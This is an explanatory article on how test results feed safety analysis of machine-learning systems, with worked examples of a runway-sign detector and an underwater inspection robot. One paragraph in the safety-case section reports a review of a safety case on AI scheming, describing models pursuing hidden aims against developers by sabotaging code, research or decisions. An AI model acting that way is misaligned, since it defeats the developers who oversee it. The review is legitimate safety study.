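# Test and evaluation in the safety analysis of machine-learning systems

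## How test results enter a safety analysis

Test and evaluation means running a system, or a component of one, and judging what the results show. Engineers have long done this for engines, brakes and flight software, and they now do it for machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to example data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The tests yield scores, such as the number of objects found out of a thousand or the hours run without a failure. These results feed into system safety analysis, which is the broader, systematic work of finding hazards, rating their risk, setting requirements and judging the risk that remains. A good score alone does not show that a system is safe enough, because that also depends on what the system is for, who is watching it and what happens when it goes wrong.

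A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A car whose emergency braking has not detected the person ahead is in a hazardous state, even if the driver then stops in time. Aviation engineers call a hazard a "failure condition." Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes verification as checking that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation as checking that they built the right system for its purpose. A sign detector could find every sign its specification covers and still fail validation because pilots need the warning at twice the specified distance.

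A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard definition, which Ryan and McDermid quote in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), includes a specific application and operating environment, so nobody can write a safety case for a trained model on its own.

### From hazard to residual risk

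The analysis starts before there is anything to test. Analysts list what could go wrong with the whole system and work out the worst credible outcome of each hazard. The severity of that outcome fixes a safety target, meaning the highest acceptable rate or probability of the hazardous event. Civil aviation has the most explicit scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aeroplanes, pairs each class of failure condition with an allowed probability:

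| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
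| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA treats these figures as aids to engineering judgment and does not ask for a numerical analysis of minor conditions. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if a critical system fails only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

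The target applies to the whole system, so analysts have to divide it among the components. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of lower-level failures cause a hazardous event and lets analysts combine their probabilities. Suppose the target for losing a warning without anyone noticing is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and any one of three faults can cause it: a dead camera, a crashed processor, or a learned detector that misses the object. Small probabilities roughly add, so if the camera is allotted 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the processor 1 × 10⁻⁶, 7 × 10⁻⁶ is left for the detector. If two faults must occur together to cause the event, their probabilities multiply, provided the faults are independent. For example, two sensors that each fail on one occasion in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

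Components can fail together, as when fog blinds two cameras at once. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure. Shared causes of failure are harder to see in software. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Two neural networks trained on similar images probably share hard cases too. The analysis also covers crew error, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to it, so applicants have to show that the crew will notice the indication and can act on it in time.

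A tester cannot directly measure a share expressed in failures per hour, because a detector gives answers per image or per object. Converting between the two requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. If the detector above encounters two relevant objects an hour, its share of 7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour becomes a miss rate (the fraction of real objects it fails to report) of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶.

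A system that handles many inputs per second needs a very low failure probability per input to meet a safety target set over a period of time. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a program that receives K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability p. The probability of at least one failure over a time t is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is close to Ktp when p is small. A ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second contains 360,000 inputs, so p must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the failure probability for the flight at 10⁻⁹.

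In a perception system, one bad frame rarely causes harm. The learned model is part of a component that also includes the software and hardware that prepare its inputs and process its outputs, and that processing can wait for several detections before it reports anything. The test requirement therefore has to state in detail what the component must do. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) shows that the instruction "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves out what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance detection is required, how much of the pedestrian can be hidden, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

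After the tests, analysts put the measured figure back into the fault tree and recompute the rate of the hazardous event. The risk left after all safety measures is the residual risk, which someone with the authority must accept or refuse. If the result falls short, the team can retrain the model, add a second sensor, hand the decision back to a person or narrow the conditions of use. Burton expects that for many applications, a convincing safety argument will be impossible without narrowing those conditions.

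Those conditions make up the operational design domain: the places, weather, users and inputs for which engineers designed the system. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. The system can use satellite positioning to check whether it is on a freeway. Detecting fog takes a camera and probably another learned model, which will make its own mistakes, so the system may leave its domain without detecting it. A runtime monitor is a separate function that watches a component in use and restricts or replaces its output when set limits are crossed. Its reliability is limited by its own sensing. Monitoring has to continue after release because new vehicles and diseases will appear that no training set contained.

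### Why a learned model needs a failure rate

In conventional engineering, failure probabilities apply to hardware, whose parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software does not wear out. As Butler and Finelli put it, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and any fault in it has been there from the start. Exhaustive testing can catch such faults in simple systems. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that there are too many states to test, or that nobody can list them all. It lets manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, which is planned and documented work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work is more rigorous where a failure would be more severe.

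Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard as offering no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". By contrast, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing. Littlewood and Strigini never liked the aviation compromise. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall paraphrasing it, or caricaturing it according to some, as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that the software achieves it, certifying the software by some other, insufficient method.

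A trained network that has stopped learning is as deterministic as ordinary code. The same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. What varies is which images the world supplies. Pai therefore defines the model's probability of failure as the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x, P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly.

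The formula is not specific to machine learning, and Butler and Finelli modelled ordinary programs in much the same way. In an ordinary program, however, a wrong output reveals a defect where the code departs from its specification, and a programmer can correct it. A learned model has no complete specification. Its data serve that purpose, and the National Academies stress that data can never cover every combination of inputs. Training also tends to sacrifice performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. Some errors remain even when everyone has done the work properly, so a record of careful development cannot support the conclusion that the model has no faults. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both a level of rigour in how engineers build a learned component and a numerical target for how often it may fail.

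The formula also shows how a failure rate can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a detector errs on one image in 10,000 in clear air and one in 100 in fog. If fog makes up 1% of the images, the overall error rate is about 0.0002. If the detector is moved to a coast where fog makes up 10%, the rate rises to about 0.0011, more than five times as high. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe a common medical example, in which a system is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used for military veterans or people in rural areas. Shift also occurs when training data leave gaps in the operational design domain or come from a simulator that does not quite match reality. Burton concludes that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for something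 as complex as automated driving, and that every measured failure rate is an approximation to the rate in service.

### Technology, application and operational concept

The right tests depend on the technology (the kind of model and how it works), the application (the task it performs) and the operational concept (who uses the system, where they use it and how, including who supervises it and what happens when it fails).

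A testing method that works for one technology can be useless for another. Testers can score an object detector on stored images because its answer to one image has no effect on the next. This doesn't work for a learned flight controller, because each command moves the aircraft and so changes what the controller senses next. The National Academies warn that such controllers can become unstable and crash. Testing them requires closed-loop tests, in simulation or in the air.

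The quantity that testers should measure can depend on the application. Littlewood and Strigini compare a system that continuously controls a dangerous process with the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Failure rate over time is a suitable measure for the controller. The shutdown system may sit idle for years, so its testers should estimate the probability that it fails when called upon, and count demands instead of hours.

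A change in the operational concept can change the rest of the safety analysis, even if the model stays the same. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a neural network that reads airport signs. If it only displays the signs to pilots, who still look out of the window and steer, its failures have minor effects. If its output goes directly into a system that controls the aircraft autonomously, it can require assurance level B or A, the two strictest in civil aviation. US military practice similarly grades software partly by how much control it has over the hardware. A test on a thousand images might be enough for the pilots' display but provide almost no useful evidence for the autonomous system.

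### When a score counts as evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts a property of the system, for instance that a detector misses fewer than one sign in a thousand by day. Evidence consists of facts, such as four misses among 10,000 signs in a test. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the hardest part. Methods such as AMLAS help engineers to build it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS as a process with a set of ready-made argument patterns.

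The safety argument has to show that the test data represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini hold that a prediction from testing is valid only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and that results from one environment do not transfer to another. Testing is also used to find faults, and a test set full of difficult edge cases is good for that, but it will give the wrong failure rate unless someone reweights the results. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) propose that independent assessors compare the training and evaluation data with samples from the place of deployment.

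A test set that covers every condition in the written operational design domain may still miss some failures. People describe the domain in human terms such as rain, darkness and road layout, whereas a network works on arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid show a picture in which an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, a failure that such a test set might not reveal.

Testers also need a correct way to judge the outputs. For images, this usually means having people draw boxes around objects and name them. The National Academies list missing boxes and wrong labels among the causes of poor models. Such mistakes also make tests unreliable: if one label in a hundred is wrong, the test can hardly confirm an error rate of one in a thousand.

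The tested version must be the same as the one in the field. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault and make the program worse by any amount, so failure-free hours from before the repair lose much of their value. The problem is worse for a learned model because retraining may change all its parameters at once, including those that produced correct answers before. Freezing the model alone is not enough, since Smith and colleagues point out that editing a setting in a configuration file, such as the threshold at which the component takes action, can change the behaviour of the whole component.

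Finally, the score must bear on a hazard. The F1 score, a popular summary of a detector's performance, combines misses and false alarms into one figure. In a braking system, a miss may mean that the car hits someone, and a false alarm may mean that the car behind runs into it. These are separate hazards with separate targets. Benchmarks that compare systems can show which one performs better, but not whether it is good enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats them as strong support for comparative arguments, such as the argument that a new system does better than a human or an older machine, provided that the comparator is fair and both face an equivalent evaluation.

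### How far testing alone can go

Suppose all of that is in order, and a system passes n independent trials without a single failure. Let p be its unknown probability of failing on any one trial. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. To find a 95% upper bound, look for the value of p at which the chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

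p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If the true value of p were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to fellow surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 1%, but cannot rule out rates much below that.

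If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure. The trials must also be independent, and a hundred frames from one video of one sign are much closer to one trial than to a hundred.

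The required test time becomes impractical at the catastrophic end of the aviation scale. Under the rule, supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion by calculating the average wait to see one failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. The wait is 10¹⁰ hours with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units running at once, and they add that budgets rarely allow more than ten. Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not make the method practical, because the bugs that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. For one program in their data, a standard model of reliability growth predicted that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years of testing.

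Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer who starts from near-total ignorance and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and then claims a median life of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before testing.

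Testing can reach the 10⁻⁹ goal for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that it would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input. Cheap computing has made such testing possible for more systems. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agree that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but say it is then uncertain whether the test harness and the means of judging outputs can be trusted completely. How far testing can go depends on the system, the other evidence and the money available, and they reject a common reading of their earlier paper that testing stops being informative at some fixed figure such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The same arithmetic, with miles in place of hours, limits what road trials can show about driverless cars.

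In practice, engineers avoid relying on a learned component alone to meet a 10⁻⁹ target. An independent backup or a runtime monitor can relax the component's share of the target to a level that tests can verify. The hard part of the safety case is then arguing that the backup is independent. Burton proposes combining direct measurement with evidence about the model's specific weaknesses and about how well later processing catches its errors. Risk models can combine such evidence, for example by simulating thousands of outcomes under varied assumptions, but they are only as good as those assumptions and their calibration against real data.

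### Safety cases and their critics

Safety cases owe much of their standing to the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified its major hazards and had them under control. Britain's nuclear and chemical industries already had similar duties. For offshore installations, Cullen's recommendation put the burden of proof on the operator, the company that knew the plant best. It had to argue that the plant was safe, not just comply with a list of rules.

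A company asked to argue that its system is safe may overlook evidence that it is not. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who published the Nimrod Review in 2009, found that the people who compiled it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe anyway. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases in general invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to support a conclusion notice what favours it. She thought analysts would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe.

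Defenders have largely taken the advice and built it into the method. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whoever writes a case to list its "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it, such as thin test coverage, an untreated hazard or the writer's bias. They also suggest drafting a whole counter-case that tries to refute the claim. None of this works well if the writers assess their own work, so Smith and colleagues want assessors who are independent of the development team and whose careers cannot suffer if they report bad news. These measures only partly solve the problem, because Bloomfield and colleagues still describe how to weigh the remaining doubts as a research topic, and the weighing often depends on a reviewer's judgment.

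Outside review can find gaps in a safety analysis. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found that the company had considered how a model might do harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. They found no numerical target for any of these three harms and no summary of the risk left after safeguards, and concluded that the overall residual risk of deploying the model was unknown.

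## A runway-sign detector and an underwater robot: from safety target to test score and back

Before testers can use a safety target, someone must turn it into a requirement on the thing they test. Pai, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, does this for a camera and a neural network that warn pilots when they are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. The example is small enough for a reader to check nearly every number by hand.

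The camera faces forward from the aircraft. Software turns its video into a series of images, and the network checks each one for a No Entry sign. Further software collects 12 results in a row and confirms a sign only if at least six of them are detections. A controller then triggers the flight warning system to alert the crew. The same controller can apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

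### Why a missing alert is a minor hazard

Pai rates a failed alert as a minor hazard, even though an aircraft that passes a No Entry sign may enter a taxiway against the traffic or roll onto a road. Pai gives this rating because the pilots have to look out for the sign themselves and slow down when they see it. The alert is extra protection for a distracted crew. The aviation scale allows a minor hazard to occur about once in a thousand flight hours.

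The rating holds only while pilots keep looking. If crews came to rely on the alert, a missing alert would become more dangerous even though the network had not changed, and no test on images would reveal the increased danger.

The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert, which means either an alert when there is no sign or no alert when there is one. The fault can start in the flight warning system, the braking controller or the learned component. Following standard practice, Pai includes random hardware failures and leaves out errors in conventional software. Including the learned component departs from that practice, because nothing has broken when a network fails to recognise a sign. Pai's definition of a model's failure probability still lets the event be given a probability.

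The system and its numbers come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai corrects that study's fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai counts it as a malfunction, because an alert can be missing while all the equipment is running normally.

The budget stays the same. Over an average flight of four hours, 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. Failures to confirm a sign get a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴. An average flight has two taxi operations, one at each end, and encounters two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

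### Twelve images and a vote

The number of images depends on how fast the aircraft moves and how quickly people react. Pai takes four figures from the earlier study: a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.43 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and a distance of 85 metres at which detection must begin.

Reaction: 15.43 × 3 ≈ 46.3 m

Braking: 15.43² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19.8 m

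Left for detection: 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 ≈ 18.9 m

The aircraft covers those 18.9 metres in about 1.2 seconds, enough time for 12 images at ten per second. That is also the minimum camera rate that Schumann lists for a related system in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*. The margin is thin, because if pilots took four seconds to react instead of three, the system would have only 3.4 metres left, enough time for two images.

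The next step is to find out how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. Let p be that miss rate. With six detections needed out of 12, the component fails when seven or more images are misses. If each image is an independent trial, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i misses among the 12 images. For p = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.68 × 10⁻⁵. Exactly eight misses add 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ and the remaining terms add almost nothing, so the total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ target. The total reaches the target at p = 0.124, which Pai sets as the maximum for the network's true miss rate. The miss rate in testing must be no higher than 0.1, which leaves a margin.

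So a network that misses one image in ten can serve in a component that misses one sign in 20,000. Changing the number of detections needed for confirmation changes how bad the network may be:

| Detections needed | Misses that prevent confirmation | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 6 | 0.083 |
| 6 of 12 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 5 of 12 | 8 | 0.172 |

The figures in the table come from solving the formula, while Pai reads a slightly higher range, 0.087 to 0.177, from a graph. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, with little justification, to choose five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. The binomial formula gives about 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the target.

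Requiring fewer detections makes false alarms easier to trigger. Pai leaves false alarms out by assuming that the scene contains nothing a network could mistake for a No Entry sign, and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic. A full analysis would assign false alarms part of the budget that now goes entirely to misses.

One of Pai's ten requirements is harder to defend. It limits the share of misses in a run of 12 images to 0.187, one standard deviation above the average of 0.1. Applied literally, this limit would fail an acceptable network. A network that misses one image in ten on average will miss three or more out of 12, a share of at least 0.25, at about 11% of signs. The limit would work better as a reason to investigate than as a pass mark.

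### How many images to test

Nobody can observe the true miss rate, so testers estimate it from a sample. Pai sizes the sample with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average over n independent samples is likely to stray from the true value:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable probability δ and solving for n gives:

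n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai accepts a probability of one in a thousand and sets the tolerance ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The formula gives 7.6009 / 0.000288 = 26,392.02, so the test needs 26,393 samples. If the network misses at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. At that rate, by the binomial formula, the probability that a sign goes unconfirmed is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is half the target.

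Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the sample size. With the same tolerance and probability, it would require only about 6,800 samples. Under both methods, halving the tolerance quadruples the sample size.

A bigger difficulty is that the samples must be independent and representative of real use, so testers cannot count all 12 images from one approach. If they took one image per approach, with two signs per flight, they would need about 13,200 flights to collect 26,393 images.

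A simulator can produce images much faster. In the test set Schumann describes for the related sign classifier, only 20% of the images were real photographs. Synthetic images may not resemble real ones, and a dataset made for one system may not suit another. *Runway Sign Classifier* requires images of signs from 10 to 16 metres away. An aircraft at 30 knots needs almost 20 metres for braking alone, so testing the warning system on such images would provide no evidence about how it performs at the distances that matter.

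The choice of score matters too. Schumann lists a requirement of at least 95% precision, the share of reported signs that are real. Precision doesn't fall when the network misses a sign, even though a missed sign leaves the pilots without a warning. Pai starts from the hazard and so requires recall, the share of real signs that the network reports, to be at least 0.9.

### When the misses come together

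The binomial formula assumes that errors on different images are independent, but the 12 images come from 1.2 seconds of one approach. If low sun dazzles the camera in one image, it will probably do so in the next. In the extreme case, all 12 images succeed or fail together, and voting doesn't reduce the miss rate. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 then leaves one sign in ten unconfirmed, which is 500 times the target.

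Much weaker dependence is enough to push the probability above the target. Suppose some signs are harder than others, so that the miss rate varies around an average of 0.1, and the correlation between misses on any two images of the same sign is only 0.1. If the miss rate follows a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary, the probability of seven or more misses rises from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.008, which is 40 times the target.

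A rare blind spot is even harder to catch. Suppose a network follows the binomial model exactly, except at one sign in a thousand, where glare prevents detection for the whole approach. Its average miss rate rises from 0.100 to 0.101. A test with a tolerance of 0.012 cannot detect that change, even though the component now misses signs at more than five times the permitted rate.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but replies that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements and that testers must not use it to verify them. They have to test the component against all ten requirements on realistic sequences of dependent images. The first requirement is the target itself, a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign in a taxi operation. A network with a blind spot could have an acceptable average miss rate and still fail this requirement.

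This is a fair answer, but it leaves the testers with most of the work. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 approaches without one unconfirmed sign. If the testers have to run that test anyway, the limit of 0.1 per image is mainly useful to developers, who need a target long before they have a complete system to test.

The per-image requirement is sufficient only if the misses are independent. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the target "by construction", because random failures lie between perfect detection and constant failure, so any network that meets the requirements should be safe enough. But the network with the modest correlation also lies between those extremes and has an average miss rate of 0.1, and it fails the target by a factor of 40.

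### If the aircraft braked by itself

*Runway Sign Classifier* also describes a version of the system that can warn of danger or brake automatically, for instance when an aircraft is about to cross a holding position without the controller's approval. The paper assigns this version assurance level C, one step stricter than the level D it gives to a simple display. Schumann's slides pair level C with major failure conditions. The FAA's scale allows a major condition about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, a hundredth of the rate for a minor one. If every share in Pai's fault tree shrank by the same factor, the learned component's target would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per taxi operation.

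Under the binomial model, a target a hundred times tighter seems to require a network only about twice as good, because the highest permitted miss rate per image falls from 0.124 to about 0.06. The network might need even less improvement, since automatic braking would also remove the pilots' three seconds of reaction time, leaving time for 42 images instead of 12.

If testers looked at whole approaches, they would need about 1.5 million without a failure instead of 15,000. A blind spot at one sign in 500,000 would account for all the failures the target allows. False alarms would also matter more, because a needless emergency stop could injure people in the cabin, while a needless alert is only a nuisance.

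*Runway Sign Classifier* tries to reach level C with two networks that have different designs and were built by different people. One learned from images generated with the FlightGear simulator and runs in MATLAB. The other learned from images from the X-Plane simulator and runs in Python. A monitor passes on an answer only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. It measures agreement on place by dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, with a threshold of 0.32. With this arrangement, each network needs to satisfy only level D.

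The arrangement protects well against false reports, because both networks would have to make the same mistake in the same place. It helps less with missed signs, because the monitor withholds the answer if either network misses the sign, so the pair reports fewer signs than either network would alone. The team chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, which allows the monitor to withhold nearly one answer in 20. The monitor marks the output as invalid when it withholds an answer, and a cautious design could respond by slowing down. The two networks also share a camera, so a dirty lens can affect both even though they were trained on different data.

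### An underwater robot and the way back up

Pai starts from a hazard and ends with requirements for a network that need not exist yet. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) work in the opposite direction in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They estimate how often a trained classifier will be wrong in use and feed the estimate into a fault tree.

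Their main case is an underwater vehicle that inspects structures on its own. They tested it in a simulated wave tank, where it followed a planned path and had to recognise six objects: its docking cage, a floating ball, a pipe, an oil barrel, a gas tank and a gas canister. The training images came from a larger simulated pool, to keep the network from memorising the wave tank. Random disturbances made each mission slightly different.

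The team looked for hazards using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Analysts go through each flow in a system with guide words such as "no value", "wrong value" or "too late" and work out what each deviation could cause. For example, a misclassification could pass a wrong value from object detection to path planning, and the vehicle might then steer erratically, come too close to a structure or hit it. The analysts also noted possible safeguards, including acoustic guidance and a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when in doubt. They then linked causes to consequences in chains of events, and each chain became a branch of a fault tree. In their example, the top event is the loss of a safe distance to a structure, and a misclassification is one of the basic events at the bottom.

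The vehicle has no safety target for the top of the tree because underwater inspection has no equivalent of the aviation severity scale. Dong and colleagues look at rules from other industries, such as the French requirement that a new railway system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They suggest that the vehicle should match the human divers and remote operators who do the job today, but they find that data on human performance are scarce and urge manufacturers and operators to collect them. Until those data exist, analysts can calculate how a better classifier would change the risk, but they can't determine whether the risk is acceptable.

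### Cells, weights and an error rate

The estimate at the bottom of the tree is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong. Dong and colleagues obtain it by dividing the space of all possible inputs into small cells and adding up the contributions:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the error rate within cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability, taken from the operational profile, that the next input falls in that cell. The sum weights the error rates of thousands of cells by these probabilities, much as an analyst might weight error rates in clear air and fog by how often each condition occurs. Low error rates in cells that the vehicle will never encounter therefore don't improve the classifier's result.

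They demonstrate the method on a toy problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points on a square into two classes. The work has four steps.

1. Choose the size of the cells. Points of different classes lie at least some minimum distance apart. If cells are smaller than that distance, all the points in one cell should belong to the same class. In the toy data the minimum is about 0.004013, so the team used cells 0.004 wide, which makes a grid of 250 by 250.
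2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. The team spread each data point into a small smooth hump and added the humps together, a technique known as kernel density estimation.
3. Estimate the error rate in each cell by drawing random points inside it and counting how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply, add up and calculate an upper confidence bound from the uncertainty in the individual estimates.

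The third step requires the correct label for each cell. A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from them. If the data come from two classes, the team conservatively counts the whole cell as wrong. Many cells contain no data, and for these the team treats the label that the classifier gives most often to the random points as correct.

The team applied the method to the toy problem and to two similar sets of artificial data:

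| Data | Error rate on test data | Estimated error rate in use | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.0180 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 |
| Sparse artificial data | 0.0800 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 |
| Dense artificial data | 0.0079 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 |

The bounds are very tight, and the ordinary test error is above them in every row, by nearly a factor of ten for the sparse data. If the test data represent real use, the two figures cannot both be good estimates of the same error rate. Part of the gap probably comes from the vote in the empty cells. When the classifier gets most of such a cell wrong, its own vote makes the wrong label count as correct, so those mistakes are not counted. The gap is largest where data are sparse, which is consistent with this explanation. The confidence bound does not reveal the problem, because it reflects uncertainty in the estimates and not the possibility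 that an assumption is false.

The estimates for images vary widely. A network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection has an estimated error rate of 4.74 × 10⁻⁴, about a fiftieth of its error rate on test images. A network that sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection has an estimated error rate of 0.3152, which falls to 0.0968 with adversarial training, in which the network is trained on deliberately disturbed images.

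Dong and colleagues also checked the method on a simpler model, CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors judge how severe COVID-19 may become in patients with cancer. Their estimate of its error rate agreed with the result of plain random sampling of 100,000 cases. This supports the arithmetic for a model with few inputs, but a model that takes images has many thousands.

### Why images are harder

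A picture from the underwater vehicle has 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers in all. Even with only two ranges for each number, the grid would have 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, a number with more than 59,000 digits. That is too many to examine, and nearly all of them would be empty.

Dong and colleagues therefore change the method for images. A second network compresses each picture to eight numbers that capture its main features, and they estimate the operational profile from these numbers. They then turn the compressed points back into pictures, draw a small region around each, test a random selection of these regions and take a weighted average of the results. This makes the calculation possible, but several of its assumptions become hard to believe.

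The data have to represent real use. Developers often collect similar numbers of examples of every object so that the network learns them all, but a real vehicle might pass a hundred pipes for every docking cage. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting for this with expert knowledge, data from similar products or observations in service. Someone then has to justify the correction as part of the argument.

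They also assume that all pictures within a small region are equally likely. Random noise in a camera might behave like this, but changes in light or murky water affect many pixels together. Under this assumption, the estimated error rate in the region around one handwritten digit is 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹, far below anything a field test could confirm. A formal verification tool could not prove that the same region was free of errors. The estimate applies to uniform random noise and is a poor guide to errors caused by a smudge on the page.

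The sampled regions all lie around images that have already been collected, so the estimate leaves out any kind of scene missing from the data. The simplified calculation also assumes that sampling the regions causes most of the uncertainty, and ignores the uncertainty in the operational profile and in each region's error rate. The full version treats the estimates as independent of one another, which the team admits is hard to justify. They list these difficulties and doubt that any method with weaker assumptions would be equally rigorous.

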